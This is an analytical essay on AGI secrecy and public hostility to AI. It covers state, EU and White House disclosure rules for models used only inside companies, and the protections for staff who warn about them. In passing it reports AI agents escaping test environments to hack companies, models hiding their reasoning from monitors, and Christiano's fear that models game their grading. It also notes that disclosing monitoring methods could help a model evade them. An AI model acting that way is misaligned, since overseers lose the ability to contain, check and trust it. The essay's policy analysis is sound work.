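Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible and that superintelligence could follow soon after. He thought that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs, understood what was about to happen. Friendly-HI's reasoning implies that those people should have protected this advantage, but Aschenbrenner put 165 pages about it online for anyone to read.

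He also started an investment fund with the same name, backed by several well-known technology investors. In August 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% after fees in the first half of the year, when the main index of American shares rose by about 6%. He had published his reasons at least six months before any of those gains.

Investors need to buy before other people are convinced, but after that they make money when others come to agree with them. Suppose a fund buys a share at $100 because it thinks the share is worth $200. Until others agree, the price may stay at $100 for years. If an essay persuades enough people to push the price to $150, the fund has made 50%. Aschenbrenner's essay was also an advertisement to clients, who could see what he believed before they gave him money.

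One fund is weak evidence, because AI shares did well in that period and a lucky investor with no theory of AGI could have made a similar return. We also hear less about funds that bet on AGI and did badly. But the case is a clear counterexample to the idea that publishing a view about AGI destroys its value. The essay was public for months while most people failed to act on it, just as the stock market took a month to react to the DeepSeek report.

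The essay that helped Aschenbrenner's fund may have harmed everyone else. In it, he urged the United States to keep its lead over China and predicted that the government would take a central role in building AGI. If the essay helped convince officials that they were in a race, it did the damage that the governance post warned about, and his investors bore none of it.

### Hostility in 2026

Friendly-HI predicted that most people would refuse AGI once they understood it, and that their opposition would hurt a well-meant project more than apathy would. Nobody could test this in 2011, but there is now some evidence, including polls in which most Americans say AI is developing too fast.

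In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November Casar said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress. Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December.

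This hostility is a success for the people who wanted a halt. In 2024 MIRI set out to persuade major powers to shut down frontier AI, and in 2026 members of Congress proposed doing so in the United States. MIRI doesn't deserve all the credit, since AI agents had hacked real companies that summer and voters also worry about their jobs. A national ban would also be less than the worldwide halt MIRI wants. But the commenters who told Friendly-HI in 2011 that opponents of AI could be useful allies now seem closer to right than Friendly-HI.

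Anthropic has fared worse. Its leaders both warned about powerful AI and built it, so the company is the closest match to the well-meant project that Friendly-HI hoped to shield. On 18 November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also objected that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to go faster. The organisers had counted over 1,000 signers by 24 November.

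Anthropic was easier to accuse of hypocrisy because it had warned that self-improving AI was dangerous, so in this case speaking out did hurt the company. However, the signers were objecting to the company's conduct, and staying silent would not have made that conduct safer. Anthropic's annualized revenue was also about $65 billion when the criticism came. Opposition on this scale might have shut down a small nonprofit in 2011, but it hasn't yet stopped Anthropic from training new models.

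Paul Christiano has less to lose than Anthropic by warning about AI because he has no product to protect, and he gains if the public becomes alarmed enough to demand a slowdown. He helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, partly as safety research. OpenAI then used the method to make ChatGPT. In November he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, 2026). He fears that training rewards models for high scores and that they are learning to game the grading.

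Hostility has so far helped the people who want AI to slow down and embarrassed a company that warned about AI while building it. That hostility could still prove too late for either of them. By the time Congress had a bill to consider, the companies the bill would restrain were already using their own models to build the next ones.

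## What companies must tell outsiders

If a company had AGI today, used it only for its own research and released nothing, none of the main rules on frontier AI would clearly require it to tell the public. California officials might receive a confidential summary of the risks within three months. European officials might be entitled to more information, depending on an untested legal question.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who would hear | What they would hear, and when |
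|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Office of Emergency Services | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | A similar summary, if the company develops or uses the model at least partly in New York |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Binding, but its reach over internal use is untested | The EU's AI Office | A general account of safety procedures, and a detailed report if the model counts as being on the market |
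| White House Accord | Voluntary | The company's own safety team, auditor and board | No report due to the government or the public |

### California and New York

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the law California enacted in September 2025. The law's main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. When such a company deploys a new model, it must publish a summary of the catastrophic risks it looked for and what it found. But the law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company that used its AGI only internally would not have to publish that summary.

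The company would still have to publish a framework describing how it manages the risks of using its models internally. But because a framework sets out procedures, it could read the same before and after the company built AGI.

The most relevant duty is to send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. On the three-month schedule, a company that built AGI the day after sending one summary would have about three months before the next was due. If AGI is equally likely to arrive on any day of the quarter, the average wait is about six and a half weeks, by which time a takeoff that was fast in Bostrom's sense would be over.

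Even a summary filed on time might not reveal AGI, because it covers risk, not capability. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A company that trusted its AGI could honestly report that this risk was low, and Kokotajlo expects the people running a secret project to trust theirs when they shouldn't.

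Companies have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Building AGI doesn't count as an incident. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, counts only if it leads to death or injury, so China's theft of Agent-2 in *AI 2027* would not by itself oblige OpenBrain to report to California. Deception by a model can count if it undermines the developer's monitoring outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The internal models that Mills's sources described, which sometimes hid their reasoning from the people checking it, might come close to meeting those conditions.

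The public can't request any of these reports under California's open-records law. The state may pass incident reports and warnings from employees to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the clause that allows this doesn't mention the quarterly summaries. A few emergency officials could therefore read a worrying summary and be unsure whom they were allowed to tell.

The law's penalties are small. The attorney general can seek at most $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of revenue for Anthropic at its annualized rate of $65 billion. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a president who wanted to keep an AGI project secret might be able to block even the confidential summaries with a carefully written contract.

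New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), but it takes effect only on 1 January 2027. Until then, the act would not require a company that had AGI to tell the state anything.

The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), follows California's law closely but is stricter in places. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours, and the office that receives the quarterly summaries may share them with other government bodies. Large developers must also register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. Officials will learn from the register which companies to watch, but not what models those companies have. The office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so it could ask about capabilities without a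 new law.

Negotiations weakened other parts of the law. The amendment cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*), and the final law does not require outside audits (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*).

### Whether European law reaches a hidden model

Most duties in the EU's AI Act begin when a company puts a product on the market. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that the Act nonetheless covers much internal use. Their reasoning runs as follows:

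1. The Act applies to AI systems that a company puts "into service", and its definition of that phrase includes supplying a system "for own use".
2. The duties for general-purpose models refer only to placing a model on the market, which seems to leave internal use out.
3. But Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages that introduce the Act, notes that a model should count as being on the market once its maker builds it into a system and puts that system into service.
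4. A company that gives its AGI tools and access to its computers has built it into such a system.

An AGI would then legally count as being on the market even if nobody could buy it. But the argument relies on a recital, which helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create duties by itself. The argument also covers only use within the EU, so a company that ran its AGI entirely from California could argue that it had never put the system into service in Europe.

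The company could also claim that it was exempt because it was doing research. One exemption covers systems built and used for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Kwon and Casper think this protects systems such as models made for safety experiments, but not an AI that speeds up work on the company's next product. Another exemption covers research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service. They think it ends when staff start relying on the system for real work. These limits are hard to apply to an AI that helps build its successor, because it is doing real work and taking part in research at the same time.

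This came into dispute in 2026, after AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI got out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, and some lawyers replied that the law's research exemption covered such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. The lawyers' argument is stronger for a short test than for an AGI that has run a company's research programme for half a year. If they win, however, companies will have good reason to call as much of their internal use as they can "testing".

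The classification determines how much European officials learn. Companies that signed the Act's code of practice must write a detailed report on a model's capabilities when they place it on the market. For a model that stays internal, officials mainly get reports of serious incidents and what the code calls a "high-level description" of the company's safety procedures. Europe's penalties are larger than those of the American states. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue, or nearly $2 billion for a company with $65 billion in revenue.

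### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) uses the phrase "morally binding". Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the accord "nonbinding", which suggests that a company would face no legal penalty under it for breaking its commitments.

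The Accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

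Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their reviews. A company with AGI today might therefore hire an auditor within weeks and still have no completed outside review when the takeoff began. None of these commitments involves telling the government or the public what a company's models can do, and although the auditor would be an outsider, they will probably have signed a confidentiality agreement.

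Federal officials might learn of AGI through a separate, voluntary framework for frontier models, which the government and leading AI companies met to discuss at the White House in early August 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government wasn't publishing the framework. A month later, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to release the text and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether the framework covers a model that a company never intends to release.

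### What officials have no way to see

Once a company sells a product, users complain about it, researchers test it and rivals take it apart. Kwon and Casper point out that a model used only inside the company produces none of this evidence, so officials know only what the company chooses to tell them. By contrast, American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit their trial plans before testing a drug on people. California and New York require AI companies to provide summaries of their risk assessments but not the underlying test results, and neither law gives officials a way to check the summaries.

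A company's framework must cover the decision to use a model "extensively internally", but neither state defines the phrase. If a dozen people used an AGI on half of a company's chips, the use would be extensive in computing power but not in number of users.

Models also change between reports. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then spends February training it further every day and connecting it to new tools. By March the system may be far more capable, yet the company could call each change too minor to report.

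Giving officials stronger powers wouldn't necessarily solve this. A federal bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let them demand a company's code, training data and model weights, but they would first have to know that the company had something worth demanding. The bill bans developers from deploying a system without complying, but that ban applies only when the system leaves the developer's custody, so a company could break the law with an internal system for years before anyone noticed.

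Kwon and Casper consider two ways to decide when duties should begin. Lawmakers could base them on how a company uses a system, such as whether it relies on the system or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. This is close to what people worry about, but only the company knows the answer. Lawmakers could instead have duties begin when a company uses more than a set amount of computing power to run a model. That is easier to verify but would miss a system that needed little. The computing threshold seems the better first warning of AGI, because it depends less on the honesty of a company with something to hide. Once a company crossed it, officials could ask what the system was doing.

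### What companies could report, and the cost

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, set out what such a report should contain. They would include any model that a company uses for privileged work, such as AI research or producing training data, even if customers can use the same model. The company would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of the models changed significantly. From a longer list, they pick four questions to start with:

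- What worrying behaviour does the company watch for in its models, and how would it respond?
- Broadly, how do the capabilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards does it have for internal models?
- What share of the changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

The question about capabilities would do the most to prevent a surprise, since an honest answer from a company with AGI would reveal a very large difference. But the word "broadly" in the question allows an answer like "somewhat stronger at coding". Charnock and colleagues also considered asking about the time horizons of the tasks that internal models perform, but gave this lower priority. That seems a mistake if the aim is to warn people, because outsiders could compare the numbers from quarter to quarter.

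A company that disclosed a sudden shift of computing power towards internal research might alert rivals to a breakthrough and make them hurry, which is the danger in the race model. The disclosure might also reveal a new training run months before the product was ready. To reduce these risks, Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing rough figures, or sending the details only to regulators and to evaluators who have signed confidentiality agreements.

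Security is harder to protect than strategy when companies disclose information, because a precise description of how a company monitors its models would help a thief and could help a misaligned model avoid detection. Charnock and colleagues therefore separate the methods a company uses to train good behaviour, which it can usually publish safely, from the detectors it uses to catch bad behaviour. Also, if companies have to publish embarrassing findings, some will stop looking for them.

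They propose a general report for the public and a detailed one for regulators or trusted evaluators. This would protect most secrets, but the public would depend on a small number of people to interpret the details and raise the alarm. Exceptions for confidentiality can also grow. SB 53 lets companies remove trade secrets and sensitive security information from what they publish, provided they describe the kind of information they removed and keep the original for five years. Anthropic gave similar reasons for heavily redacting METR's assessment.

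Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders might be unable to verify a report, but they think companies have little incentive to mislead, partly because a written record could count against them later. That is plausible for a company that expects to face the same regulators in five years, but much less plausible for leaders who expect to have superintelligence in five months and fear that the government will stop them.

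Giving outsiders access is a better check. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a risk assessment it has published. They did so voluntarily, and any of them could decline next time.

### A rule that depends on the company's own judgement

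Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview shows how hard it is to tell whether a company has kept a voluntary promise. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report and a new version of its safety policy, and its staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview. The policy says a risk report will cover every public model, as well as internal models "when we determine" that they could pose significant risks beyond those of the public ones.

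Readers who later noticed the dates asked whether the February report should have covered Mythos. The 24-hour review before wide internal use suggests that Anthropic already suspected the model was unusual. In Anthropic's defence, a company may not know on the first day of use how dangerous a model is, and under the policy the duty to report begins only once the company has decided that.

The dates are poor evidence for some readers' suspicion that Anthropic timed things to keep Mythos out of the report. A company with this aim could have waited until 25 February to give staff the model, leaving no doubt that the report came first. Anthropic later covered the model in a separate risk update.

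The wording is the larger problem, because the duty depends on what Anthropic had determined. An outsider could prove a breach only by showing what its staff believed at the time. A deadline that started at first internal use would be much easier to check. SB 53 can make such promises enforceable, because it penalises large developers that don't follow their own published frameworks, but a company can easily comply with a duty that applies only "when we determine" something.

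### Staff as a source of warning

If a company says nothing and officials can't inspect it, its employees may be the only people who can warn anyone. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors at least quarterly. New York's law has no such protections.

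California's whistleblower protections are narrow. They cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who only helped build the AGI might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The protections apply to reports made to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act, but not to reports made to journalists, members of the public or independent evaluators. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe there is a danger or a violation, and the existence of AGI is not in itself either one.

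The limits of this list became important in October 2026. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

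All three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't judge who is right without knowing what information was shared and what the researchers were allowed to share. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company needs rules about secrets, and someone whose job is to brief an evaluator could break one while trying to do the job well. But the effect on other staff doesn't depend on who is right. Evaluators such as METR rely partly on interviews with employees, and those who think a frank answer could get them fired will be more guarded.

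SB 53 would probably not have protected a conversation with METR, because METR is a private organisation. If Korbak had instead taken a well-founded warning of catastrophe to California's attorney general, and shown that the warning contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired Korbak anyway.
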